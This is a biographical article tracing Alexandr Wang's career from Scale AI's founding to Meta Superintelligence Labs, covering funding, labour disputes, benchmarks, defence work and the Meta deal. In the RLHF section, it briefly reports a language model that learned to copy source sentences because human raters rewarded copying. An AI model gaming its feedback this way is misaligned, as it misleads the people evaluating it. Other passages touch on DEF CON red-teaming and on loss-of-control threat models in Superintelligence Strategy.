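# Alexandr Wang: professional biography from Scale AI to Meta Superintelligence Labs

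## Early jobs, MIT and the founding of Scale AI (to 2018)

Alexandr Wang (born January 1997) is an American entrepreneur who has been Meta's chief AI officer since June 2025. He leads the company's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He previously ran Scale AI, which he founded with Lucy Guo in 2016. Scale AI sells AI developers labelled data for training their models.

### Los Alamos and the first jobs

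Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, home of the laboratory that developed the first atomic bombs. His parents, immigrants from China, worked there as physicists. In 2024, he recalled a town where every adult was a scientist who had pledged to work for the country's security (quoted in Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025, *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet*). That description suited his business, since Scale was already selling to the US military.

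He began entering national math and coding contests in sixth grade, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet Alexandr Wang, the 28-Year-Old Who Went from MIT Dropout to Billionaire*. He was a finalist in the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest for school students, in 2012 and 2013. In 2013 he also qualified for the Math Olympiad Program, a summer camp that prepares the top American school students for international math competitions, and in 2014 he made the US Physics Team.

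Wang finished high school a year early and went straight to work in Silicon Valley. Before university, he worked at Addepar, which makes software for wealth managers, and Quora, a question-and-answer website. *Alexandr Wang*, a short biography on Scale AI's blog, lists him as a software engineer at Addepar, a technical lead at Quora and an algorithm developer at Hudson River Trading, a firm that uses software to trade securities at high speed. It does not give dates for these jobs.

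In July 2015 Fortune (2015) republished a Quora answer by Wang about being a teenager in Silicon Valley. He was working at Quora when he wrote it and had spent about a year in the Valley, having taken a full-time tech job immediately after high school. His first job therefore began around the middle of 2014. Some biographies say he started at Addepar, while Entrepreneur says he spent a gap year at Quora. Both are probably right, with a short stint at Addepar coming first, but the order is not settled. His job at Hudson River Trading was an internship, which biographers place around his time at MIT but do not date to the month.

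His duties are nearly as unclear. He mentioned no title in the 2015 answer. He wrote about impostor syndrome, having almost no computer science experience beyond programming contests, and having to overcome the expectation that a teenage hire would be a risk. He had also begun to question whether he needed college.

### MIT and Y Combinator

Wang entered MIT in the autumn of 2015 and studied AI and machine learning. In a talk at Stanford, *Better AI Through Better Data* (Stanford eCorner, 2022), he recalled that Google had just released TensorFlow, its free software for building neural networks, and that Google's subsidiary DeepMind had presented AlphaGo, a program that beat a top professional at the board game Go. A reporter walked around campus asking students what they thought of it. Wang became convinced that AI was going to be big.

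Wang has said that the idea for the company came from wanting to put a camera in his fridge so he would know when his roommates were stealing his food. Suitable neural networks existed, but to train one he would have needed pictures of a vast number of foods and of all the ways a person might take them out. He gave up after two hours. He concluded that a model is only as good as the data it learns from, and that few people were working on the data. He thought a company could make this part of AI easy to buy, as Amazon's cloud business had done for computing and Stripe had done for online payments.

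Wang stayed at MIT for one year. In his June 2025 memo on leaving Scale, he wrote that he had started the company "right out of freshman year of MIT" (quoted in Paoli, 2025, *Self-made billionaire college dropout Alexandr Wang signs $14.3 billion deal*).

By the time of the Stanford talk, Scale had a $7 billion valuation and a well-practised founding story that was tidier than what the founders did and said in 2016.

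Wang had met Guo at Quora, where she was a product designer. She had left Carnegie Mellon University on a Thiel Fellowship, a grant from the investor Peter Thiel for young people who skip or quit university. She had also been the first female designer at Snap, the maker of Snapchat. Goldman and Garfinkle report that Guo recruited Wang and was the company's first chief executive. In the summer of 2016 the two joined Y Combinator, which funds and coaches startups.

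Wang and Guo turned to data labelling only after joining Y Combinator. Guo told the blogger Sonny, in *Interview with Lucy Guo the COO and Co-Founder of Scale!*, that the accelerator had accepted them for a mobile healthcare assistant that would find good doctors and book appointments. She said they never developed it because they spent all their time phoning doctors themselves. They began to wish for software that would pass such chores to other people, asked around, and found that almost every company had similar chores. Jared Friedman, the Y Combinator partner who worked with them, told Goldman and Garfinkle that the pair spent most of that first summer working out what to build.

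The product they settled on became public on July 26, 2016, in Y Combinator's *Scale is an API for human labor* (2016). An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands through which one program requests something from another. Usually a machine carries out the request, but with Scale's API a human contractor did. A customer's program might request the figures in a scanned document, the right category for a post, or a phone call to a shop, and it received the answer within minutes. In this interview Guo traced the idea to content moderation at Quora and Snapchat, where somebody had to look at each image that users flagged. She did not mention the doctors, but the two accounts are compatible.

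In 2016, customers could already buy cheap online labour through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks. Wang said, without giving a source, that 40% of the work that came back was spam, and he blamed the fact that workers weren't vetted. To guard against bad answers, customers had to send the same task to several people and take the most common answer. Scale set itself apart by promising to check its contractors so that a customer could trust the first reply. Guo told Sonny that Scale charged its costs plus a margin that depended on volume.

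AI was less prominent in this pitch than one would expect from the Stanford talk. Guo said companies still lacked data for their algorithms and were using people for tasks they claimed "AI" was doing. Wang expected that the data passing through Scale would eventually let it automate 90% of requests, with people handling the uncertain 10%. Neither founder presented training data for other companies' models as the main business.

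Scale introduced its services in steps, according to the launch dates in Product Hunt's *Scale*, a listing on a site where makers announce new products. It released an image-recognition service in September 2016 and audio transcription in December. On June 29, 2017, eleven months after its first announcement, it launched a service that produced training data for self-driving cars. A version for three-dimensional sensor data followed in February 2018. The team also looked for customers in person. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, quotes Wang on going "booth to booth with a laptop with a demo on it" at a computer-vision conference.

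### How a street image becomes training data

In data labelling, people mark up images, text or other material so that a model can learn from it. An image might be a photograph from a test car stopped at a busy crossing.

The car company's engineers first decide what they want labeled. They might write "Label all of the pedestrians," which is close to the example in Software Engineering Daily's podcast interview *Scale Self-Driving with Alexandr Wang*. That instruction leaves unclear how to label a woman pushing a bicycle, a pair of legs behind a parked van, or a man on a poster. Two sensible people could treat each of these differently, and a model that learns from inconsistent labels will itself be inconsistent. So whoever designs the task writes a rule for each case and adds examples. The customer's program then sends Scale the image, the categories and the rules.

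A worker opens the picture, draws a box or an outline around each pedestrian and picks the category. Wang told the Stanford audience that software should do as much of this as it can, leaving people the edges and the hard judgements. He also explained how Scale trained non-experts as of 2022. Its system tracked which kinds of difficult case each annotator handled well and which they got wrong, then showed them more of the kinds they got wrong. He likened this to medical school, which he described as years of practice in recognising patterns. Guo, while still at Scale, told Sonny that quality control and screening workers' skills were among the company's biggest challenges.

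The boxes then need checking. A reviewer can do this, or two workers can mark the same image and a program can compare the results. Engineers commonly measure the agreement by "intersection over union", the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Scores range from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose two workers each draw a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high around the same man, but one box is 4 pixels further to the right. The boxes share 36 × 100 = 3,600 pixels and together cover 4,400, which gives a score of about 0.82. Labels that score below a set minimum go back for correction before reaching the customer.

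The car company receives a list of coordinates with a category for each set. Its engineers add the list and the photograph to a large collection of others and train their model on all of it. The cars keep recording as they drive and send the recordings back, so there are always new scenes to label, and the company can send an improved model to every car. Much of this material comes from sensors other than cameras, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in which a worker has to find the pedestrian. Scale's February 2018 release was for this kind of data.

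Car companies paid for the work because they had no free source of labels. As Wang explained at Stanford, Google and Facebook get free labels when people click on search results or videos, because each click shows what interests the user. People don't label pedestrians this way as they drive. A developer whose software must tell a person from a windblown plastic bag, in Goldman and Garfinkle's example, needs people to identify which is which, over and over. It could hire and manage those people itself, as large technology firms did, but the self-driving startups of 2017 had plenty of investors' money and good reason to spend their engineers' time on other work.

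### Remotasks

Marking every object in a street scene is slow, so Scale needed many more workers for it than for sorting posts or making phone calls. In 2017 it created Remotasks, its own online platform for hiring freelancers, mainly to work on images and driving data. The freelancers dealt with Remotasks instead of Scale, which dealt with the car companies.

People in the Philippines were among the first to use the platform. The African's *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in digital sweatshops* (2023), a syndicated Washington Post report, dates their work to as early as 2017. Scale did not incorporate its Philippine company, Smart Ecosystem Philippines, until 2019. The freelance model let Scale use workers in low-wage countries without employing them. It also suited the training system Wang later described, because newcomers could learn one type of task at a time. Pay on the platform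 became a public controversy some years later, but according to Guo it was already contentious inside the company before she left.

### Guo's exit

Guo left Scale in 2018, the year Forbes put both founders on its "30 Under 30" list. Accounts of her departure differ, and they tend to conflate it with the change of chief executive.

A person familiar with the matter told Goldman and Garfinkle that the founders could not get along, that each objected to how the other was doing the job, and that the board sided with Wang, who became chief executive. Guo, however, told the same reporters that Wang proposed the change after the Series A, the company's first large round of venture capital, because he thought he would be "better as the face of an API company". She said she agreed because titles mattered little to her. Her interview with Sonny gives her account some support. She was chief operating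 officer when she gave it, so she evidently stayed at Scale in another senior post after the change.

Guo's departure looks less amicable. VnExpress' *From trading Pokémon cards to tech empire* says Wang fired her after a dispute over the company's direction. Guo has described the split more mildly, as "a difference of opinion" and, in a quote published by Contrary Research, a "division in culture and ambition alignment". She was more specific in TIME's *Former Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang on AI’s Potential and Its ‘Deficiencies’*, where she called the payment of contract workers one of their "clashing points". She said she wanted to make sure the workers were paid on time, while Wang cared more about growth. Scale has said that late payments are exceedingly rare and that it keeps improving.

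Most of this account lacks Wang's side. Meta declined to make him available to Goldman and Garfinkle, and their article doesn't include his version of the break. Guo's remarks about the workers date from 2025, after years of bad press about their pay, when saying she had been on their side carried no risk for her. The remarks may be true, but they are one founder's recollection of an argument from seven years earlier.

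Lucy Guo kept a stake of roughly 5%, which later made her a billionaire, and went into venture capital. Meta writes in its official biography, *Alexandr Wang*, that he "founded Scale AI in 2016 as a 19-year-old MIT student", and does not mention Guo. When Y Combinator introduced the company in July 2016, it named the founders as Lucy Guo and Alexandr Wang, in that order.

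## Scale AI's growth in data, evaluation and defence (2019 to May 2025)

After Guo left, Wang ran Scale without a co-founder. Over the next six years, investors' valuation of the company rose from about $1 billion to about $25 billion. At the start of that period, Scale labelled street scenes for car companies. By the end, most of its business came from language models, and Wang was well known in Washington.

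### Funding, revenue and a fortune on paper

In August 2019, Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, invested $100 million in Scale at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Tiger Global later offered to invest at a valuation of $3.2 billion, triple the previous one, according to Clark and Bernard, in *AI Startup Scale Offered Funding at $3 Billion Valuation*. On March 31, 2021, *How 24-year-old Alexandr Wang grew Scale AI into a $3.5 billion powerhouse* (De Luce, 2021) gave the company's value as $3.5 billion. In April, Scale raised $325 million at a valuation of $7.3 billion, according to Goldman (2024), in *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation*.

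The April round made Wang a billionaire on paper. In a 2022 profile, Forbes estimated his stake at 15%, which would have been worth about $1.1 billion at the April valuation of $7.3 billion and $525 million at the March valuation. These figures value all his shares at the price investors paid for a small part of the company. Some accounts give his age at the time as 24 and others as 25. He was born in January 1997, so he was 24 when the round closed and 25 when Forbes named him the world's youngest self-made billionaire in May 2022.

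Then growth slowed, and in January 2023 Wang cut a fifth of the staff. He wrote that he had assumed growth would continue when he was hiring, and that the change in the economy was "something I failed to predict" (quoted in Business Standard's *We are laying off 20% of workforce*). According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the hiring followed a surge in demand that began in late 2020, which Wang had taken for "our new normal". OpenAI had released ChatGPT six weeks before the cuts, and the boom it started soon brought Scale more work than the self-driving industry had.

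By May 2024, when Scale raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $14 billion, generative AI accounted for 90% of its business. Wang told Goldman that annual recurring revenue had tripled in 2023 and would reach $1.4 billion by the end of 2024, and that Scale would be profitable by then.

Scale's revenue for 2024 was about $870 million. According to The Information, it had told prospective investors to expect more than $1 billion, and it also missed its profit target. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025) put the annualized rate at the end of the year at $1.5 billion. That rate projects recent sales over a full year, so a fast-growing company can miss its calendar-year target and still reach the rate Wang predicted. Scale expected $2 billion in sales in 2025. Investors were evidently satisfied, because by the spring of 2025 the company was arranging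 a sale of existing shares at a valuation of about $25 billion.

### From street scenes to language models

Scale's new business relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of which of its answers are better. A model trained only to predict text may reply to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online, and RLHF trains it to answer instead.

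First, workers write good replies to sample prompts, and engineers train the model to imitate them. The model then produces several replies to a new prompt, and a worker ranks them for accuracy, usefulness and tone. Engineers use thousands of these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores replies. They commonly fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, and the training program adjusts it towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

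Goldman and Garfinkle report that in 2019 Scale took part in some of the first RLHF experiments on language models, with an OpenAI team whose members later founded Anthropic. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes the experiments. Scale's workers picked the best of four passages written by versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. When trained to summarise articles, the model learned to copy whole sentences from them. The researchers suspected that this was because workers had been using copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

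*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), a later OpenAI paper, showed how valuable such judgements could be. OpenAI used about 40 contractors hired through Scale and the freelance site Upwork, and people preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with much the same method, and in August 2023 it named Scale its preferred partner for customers who wanted to adapt GPT-3.5 to their own needs.

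In the early language tasks, workers wrote haikus, summarised news and composed stories in languages such as Xhosa and Urdu, according to Ngo (2025) in *From MIT dropout to AI mogul*. As models improved, fewer people could tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. A worker without legal training, for example, can't reliably rank two answers about contract law. Scale therefore began recruiting lawyers, accountants, poets and people with doctorates, mostly through its second platform, Outlier. Job listings offered them about $30 to $60 an hour, Goldman found. Remotasks kept the automotive work, but shut down in several countries early in 2024, including Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan.

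Goldman asked Wang why someone with a doctorate would spend time rating chatbots. He answered that a researcher whose work only a handful of people understand could now have "society-level impact". He also described a newer kind of task, in which a model drafts something like a research paper and experts improve it. Asked whether AI-generated data would make the experts unnecessary, he said the future was "hybrid" and that people would be needed to verify what the models produced.

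Scale sold this work to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere at the same time. Wang presented the company as a neutral supplier that built no leading model.

### Pay and working conditions

Nobody outside Scale knew how many people did the work. Remotasks claimed to have more than 240,000 workers, while a lawyer suing the company estimated about 60,000 contractors. Wang declined to give CNN a number in 2023.

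That August The Washington Post published an investigation of Remotasks in the Philippines. Its reporters interviewed 36 current and former freelancers, and 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. One woman spent four hours on a task that was supposed to pay $2 and received 30 cents. Workers said they sometimes earned more than the local minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day, but often earned less. A former employee of Scale's Philippine company said some rates had fallen from $10 a task to less than one cent in 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela.

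Thirty-six interviews cannot show how common the problem was among at least 10,000 Filipino workers. But the reporters also saw internal messages on the platform in which supervisors regularly announced late or missing payments. Those messages are hard to reconcile with Scale's statement that late payments were exceedingly rare. The company's spokesperson also said that trained specialists reviewed pay disputes.

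A month earlier, researchers had given Remotasks one point out of ten for fair work, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New Oxford Report Sheds Light on Labour Malpractices* (2023). The ten points cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform can lose a point because it breaks a standard or because the researchers find no good evidence that it meets one, so a score of one does not prove nine violations. No platform scored above five, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored zero. Scale said it was "disappointed" and that it had always designed the work to be flexible. Remotasks had scored two in 2022, and it scored two again in the ratings by Fairwork (2025), the Oxford-based project behind all three reports. Both points in 2025 were for working conditions.

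The lawsuits came from workers in the United States, where Scale paid more. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued the company in San Francisco. He accused it of promising $25 to $40 an hour and then cutting or refusing pay when a project ran past its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). His complaint also named Wang as a defendant and described software that took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by a law firm that represents employees.

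McKinney's main legal claim was that Scale should have treated its workers as employees. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. The second condition was a problem for Scale because data labelling was its usual business. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, about 1.4% of its 2024 revenue, and the court has given the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. By settling, Scale avoided a ruling on whether its workers were employees.

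Two more suits followed in January 2025. One made similar claims about wages and was still in pre-trial that May. In the other, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, workers said they suffered psychological harm from writing and reviewing violent or abusive material without adequate support. Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content* describes that case as pending in federal court.

On May 9, 2025, Chloe Agape, a New York worker who had been a contractor and then an employee, filed another suit over unpaid time and missed breaks. The same day, the US Department of Labor dropped an inquiry, begun by August 2024, into Scale's compliance with federal wage law. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* links that decision to the Trump administration's looser enforcement on contract work, so the dropped inquiry is weak evidence that Scale had complied. Scale told Gazetteer SF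 that feedback from its workers was "overwhelmingly positive" and that it would fight inaccurate claims. The outcome of Agape's case is unclear, and the California settlement may not cover her because she was based in New York.

### SEAL and Humanity's Last Exam

Scale could also use the experts it paid to judge answers to compare models. In August 2023 it supplied the software for a public event at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, where visitors tried to make leading models misbehave. Later that year it founded the Safety, Evaluation and Alignment Lab (SEAL). In May 2024 SEAL began publishing rankings of models based on questions that it kept private. Once a benchmark's questions are online, they may end up in a model's training data and raise its score through memorisation.

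In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, made Scale an outside evaluator. The two would design tests together, and developers could volunteer their models and choose whether to share the results with the government. The arrangement gave the institute more testing capacity than its small staff could provide, but it also meant Scale would evaluate its own customers' models. In April 2025 Scale, which sold training data, released a product that tested models for weaknesses and indicated what extra training data might fix them.

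SEAL's best-known test is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that Scale made with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and released in January 2025. Models were already scoring above 90% on some older academic tests, which left little room to measure further progress. The final version of the new exam has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects, from classics to rocket engineering, and mathematics has the largest share. A typical question has a short answer that a program can check but that is hard to find with a web search. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, competing for a share of $500,000 in prizes.

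The organisers first put each proposed question to several leading models. In general, only questions that the models got wrong went on to human reviewers. This filtering partly explains the low scores at release, because the models scored were the same ones or much like them. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 3%, its reasoning model o1 about 9%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 slightly more.

The scores soon rose. In February 2025, within two weeks of the release, OpenAI reported 26.6% for a research tool that could browse the web. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% without such tools in November 2025, and the strongest models now answer well over half the questions. Systems that can search or run code have an advantage over the first models tested, but that doesn't explain all of the improvement.

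The answer key also has problems. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated in July 2025 that about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published research. The exam's makers then had experts recheck questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found disagreement on about 18%. A model would have to repeat some mistakes to get a perfect score. Even with a flawless key, the exam would measure expert knowledge and reasoning on closed questions, which is a narrower skill than doing research.

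### Defence contracts and the race with China

Wang has said that growing up in Los Alamos drew him to national security, and that a trip to China in 2019 strengthened that interest. Scale began working for the US government in 2020, starting with systems for satellite images and other geographic data. By the time of the 2022 Forbes profile, it had three Army and Air Force contracts worth up to $110 million, depending on what the government ordered. A separate agreement in January 2022, worth up to about $250 million, made Scale's tools available to federal agencies more broadly.

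In May 2023 Scale installed Donovan, its software for military planners, on a classified network of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Officers can use Donovan to question a language model about orders, field reports and intelligence that would take hours to read. In February 2024 the Pentagon's AI office gave Scale a one-year contract to work out how the military should test language models, even though Scale also sold the Pentagon software that uses them. As part of the method, military specialists would write questions and approved answers to check a model's replies against.

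Thunderforge, a contract announced in March 2025, extended Scale's work further into military command. Scale leads a group of companies, including Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril, in building AI that helps plan the movements of ships, aircraft and other forces. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale said people would oversee the system.

In July 2023 Wang, whose company prepared military data for AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the US risked falling behind China in military AI. He urged the Pentagon to stop wasting the data it collected and to start more projects like Maven, its program for analysing drone footage with AI.

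That November he and the investor Nat Friedman hosted about 100 officials, executives and investors at a retreat in Utah on AI and national security. One guest told Goldman and Garfinkle that he was put off by Wang's "theatrical hawkishness", which he took as an effort to win over the security establishment. A former defence official thought Wang was very clever to engage in Washington politics, which many people find distasteful, and said he understood that it had to be done. The day after the retreat, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within 48 hours Wang and Friedman were each approached about running the company temporarily, and both declined.

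In January 2025, just after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Scale bought a full page in The Washington Post for a letter from Wang with the message "America must win the AI war". At a technology conference in Qatar the next month, an interviewer asked the audience who agreed with that message, and almost no one raised a hand. Wang replied that AI was bound to affect national security and that he worried about China getting ahead.

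His most disputed claim was about DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose R1 model had just matched leading American ones at a reportedly low cost. On January 23, 2025, Wang told CNBC that DeepSeek was top or roughly level with the best American models, citing results from Humanity's Last Exam. He then said that, as he understood it, the company had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips but could not admit it because American rules barred their sale to China. He offered no evidence. Elon Musk agreed with the claim on X, replying "Obviously".

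DeepSeek said in its technical report that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on just 2,048 H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules of the time. That figure covers only one training run, not all the chips DeepSeek owned. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the same generation, but that only about 10,000 of them were H100s. The others were mostly versions that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. If that estimate is right, Wang was roughly correct about the total but wrong about the type, and his claim amounted to an accusation of breaking export controls because of the type of chip he named. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied with the controls.

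### *Superintelligence Strategy*

In March 2025 Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper addressed the danger of one country gaining too great a lead in superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. They argued against a secret American crash program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build such AI, because China would notice and respond.

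Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that if one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to stop it. The state might gain the power to dominate every other state if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Rivals could first use spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. A government that expected this would have reason not to try. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and said it already described the position of the great powers. To make it more stable, they wanted states to spell out what would provoke an attack and to build data centres away from cities. They also proposed keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities from terrorists and making more chips in the United States, so Wang still supported competing with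 China.

One main objection is that states may be unable to see the trigger. A rival can detect a missile launch, but an AI project advances gradually inside a building. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that deterrence requires a line that states can see a rival crossing while there is still time to act.

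"Superintelligence Strategy" answers that big AI projects are hard to hide because they need enormous data centres and large staffs, and because AI companies' security is weak enough for foreign spies to learn a good deal. This is a convincing argument that rivals could detect a project, but a less convincing one that they could tell how close it is to success, especially if progress suddenly accelerates. The paper itself says that progress might accelerate through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, with little or no human work. It includes attempts at this among the projects that rivals should deter, and Wang publicly warned about recursive self-improvement in November 2026.

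## The Meta deal and the first months of Meta Superintelligence Labs (April 2025 to March 2026)

In April 2025, a month after Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, Meta released Llama 4, its newest family of open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Developers were disappointed. Meta had advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers, but had earned it with an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. Critics accused the company of inflating its scores and rushing the release. Goldman and Garfinkle report that Meta called the claims of gaming "simply not true" and blamed early bugs for the model's mixed performance. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different versions for different benchmarks to get better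 results.

### The call and the memo

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, already knew Wang. Meta had bought data from Scale since 2019 and had invested in its 2024 funding round. After Llama 4, Zuckerberg began asking Wang for advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Wang was in a staff meeting when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask if he had time for a call. Zuckerberg remembers the call lasting about 44 minutes.

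Two days later Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. He wrote that Meta did not need many people, because "talent density is the thing that matters", and that it had to be willing to start again. Zuckerberg was unhappy with where Llama 4 was heading and ready to rebuild the team.

The two men gave this account themselves eighteen months later, when they had a new model to promote. They were speaking on *Muse Wonder* (2026), an episode of Cheeky Pint, the podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. The part about small teams is not just hindsight, because Zuckerberg had also stressed "talent density" in an earlier interview, Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. In that interview, he said he had started the lab because Meta was not on course to reach the frontier.

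Before the deal, Wang had also told Zuckerberg that he thought Meta could benefit from advanced AI, because he expected AI to take over people's chores and leave them more time for friends and hobbies, which were what they used Meta's apps for. He recalled this in an interview with the podcaster David Senra, published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). He also said that the deal took only five or six weeks from the first call. Counting back from the announcement on June 12 puts that call in early May, not April, so he may have been counting to a private agreement.

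### What Meta bought

Zuckerberg first proposed that Wang join Meta, but Wang resisted. He said that if he left, Scale's investors would have to get an immediate and worthwhile return, a person familiar with the negotiations told Goldman and Garfinkle. During May, Meta's proposed investment grew from $5 billion to $14.3 billion.

Meta received 49% of Scale for that sum, implying a value of about $29.2 billion for the whole company ($14.3 billion ÷ 0.49). Some early reports, including Particle's *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort*, put the investment at $14.8 billion. The final figure was $14.3 billion, or $14.35 billion according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale.

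Scale distributed the money to its shareholders and to employees with vested equity, and they remained part-owners. Someone who had owned 1% of the company would have received about $143 million and still owned 0.51% of it. At that rate, Lucy Guo's stake of roughly 5% would have brought her about $715 million, close to the $750 million that Goldman and Garfinkle say she received. They write that Wang's stake was reportedly worth $5 billion.

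Meta's shares carried no vote, and the company did not plan to take a seat on Scale's board, according to RTÉ. Wang kept his board seat. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* cites a person familiar with the terms as saying that Meta would transfer its voting rights to him. This may have given Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, voting control of Scale, which he had not had before.

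Meta also agreed to spend at least $500 million a year on Scale's data for five years. If Wang left Meta, each of Meta's shares in Scale would convert into 1.5 shares. If this applied to the whole stake, Meta's ownership would rise from 49% to 59%. Everyone else's share would shrink, including Wang's, so he had a strong financial reason to stay.

*Meta reportedly plans $10 billion investment in Scale AI* (The Decoder, 2025) cites a CNBC report that Meta chose a minority stake to avoid the regulatory risks of a full takeover. American law requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies before large purchases of voting shares, but generally not before purchases of non-voting shares. The agencies can still investigate those purchases, but they do not review them automatically.

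Meta had particular reason to be careful that June because a judge had yet to rule in the Federal Trade Commission's suit to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The trial had ended on May 27, according to Meta's quarterly report (2025), and the judge ruled for Meta in November. Arrangements like the Scale deal were becoming common. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* compares it to Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI. In each, a large company hired a startup's leaders without buying the startup outright.

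### Scale without Wang

Wang took about ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees with him. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber executive, became interim chief executive. Some investors accepted the argument that Meta's sales staff would find Scale new customers, but one told Newcomer, "There's not a future of Scale as Scale."

They had good reason to worry about customers. A laboratory that orders training data shows its supplier outputs from unreleased models, and the tasks it orders show what it plans to improve next. Scale had been neutral, but now a competitor owned almost half of it. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 but pulled back, and OpenAI wound down its work, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. Google's planned spending equalled 23% of Scale's 2024 revenue. Droege responded in a blog post that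 Scale remained independent and would not favour any company's models.

In July 2025 Scale laid off roughly 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Droege told employees that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. He shifted investment from data labelling towards building AI applications for large companies and government agencies.

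In September, Droege told an audience in Washington, "We've grown every single month since the deal happened." Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reports that he put the applications business at $200 million to $300 million and called the data business "very, very large". Scale had just won a Defense Department contract worth up to $100 million, after a $99 million deal with the Army.

Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, up to 15% more than in 2024 but half of the $2 billion it had expected before the deal (*Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) calls 2025 the best year in Scale's history and says the company reached an annual run rate of $1 billion. Its reported run rate at the end of 2024 had been $1.5 billion. Companies calculate run rates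 differently, but most likely sales fell sharply around the time of the deal and then grew from the lower level. Droege's statement would then be true but less impressive than it sounds. Meta's minimum purchases also amount to half of a billion-dollar year, so the total is little guide to how well Scale was doing with other customers.

Scale survived, but it grew more slowly and depended less on the leading laboratories. Droege still had the interim title in May 2026, though Forbes found that people inside the company saw him as its long-term leader. Francis deSouza took over as chief executive in July.

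### Recruiting for the new laboratory

On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg told Meta's staff in a memo that he was creating Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), with the aim of "personal superintelligence for everyone". MSL combined the teams that built Llama, the teams that built AI products, and Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), the research group LeCun had started in 2013. It also included a new lab that would develop the next generation of models. Wang would lead the whole division as Meta's first chief AI officer.

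Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, would lead MSL with Wang and run its work on products and applied research. He was a longtime investor in Scale and had hosted the Utah retreat with Wang in 2023. Daniel Gross, Friedman's partner in a venture capital fund, also joined. Gross had been running Safe Superintelligence, a startup that Meta had tried and failed to buy.

Zuckerberg's memo named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it felt as though someone was "breaking into our home".

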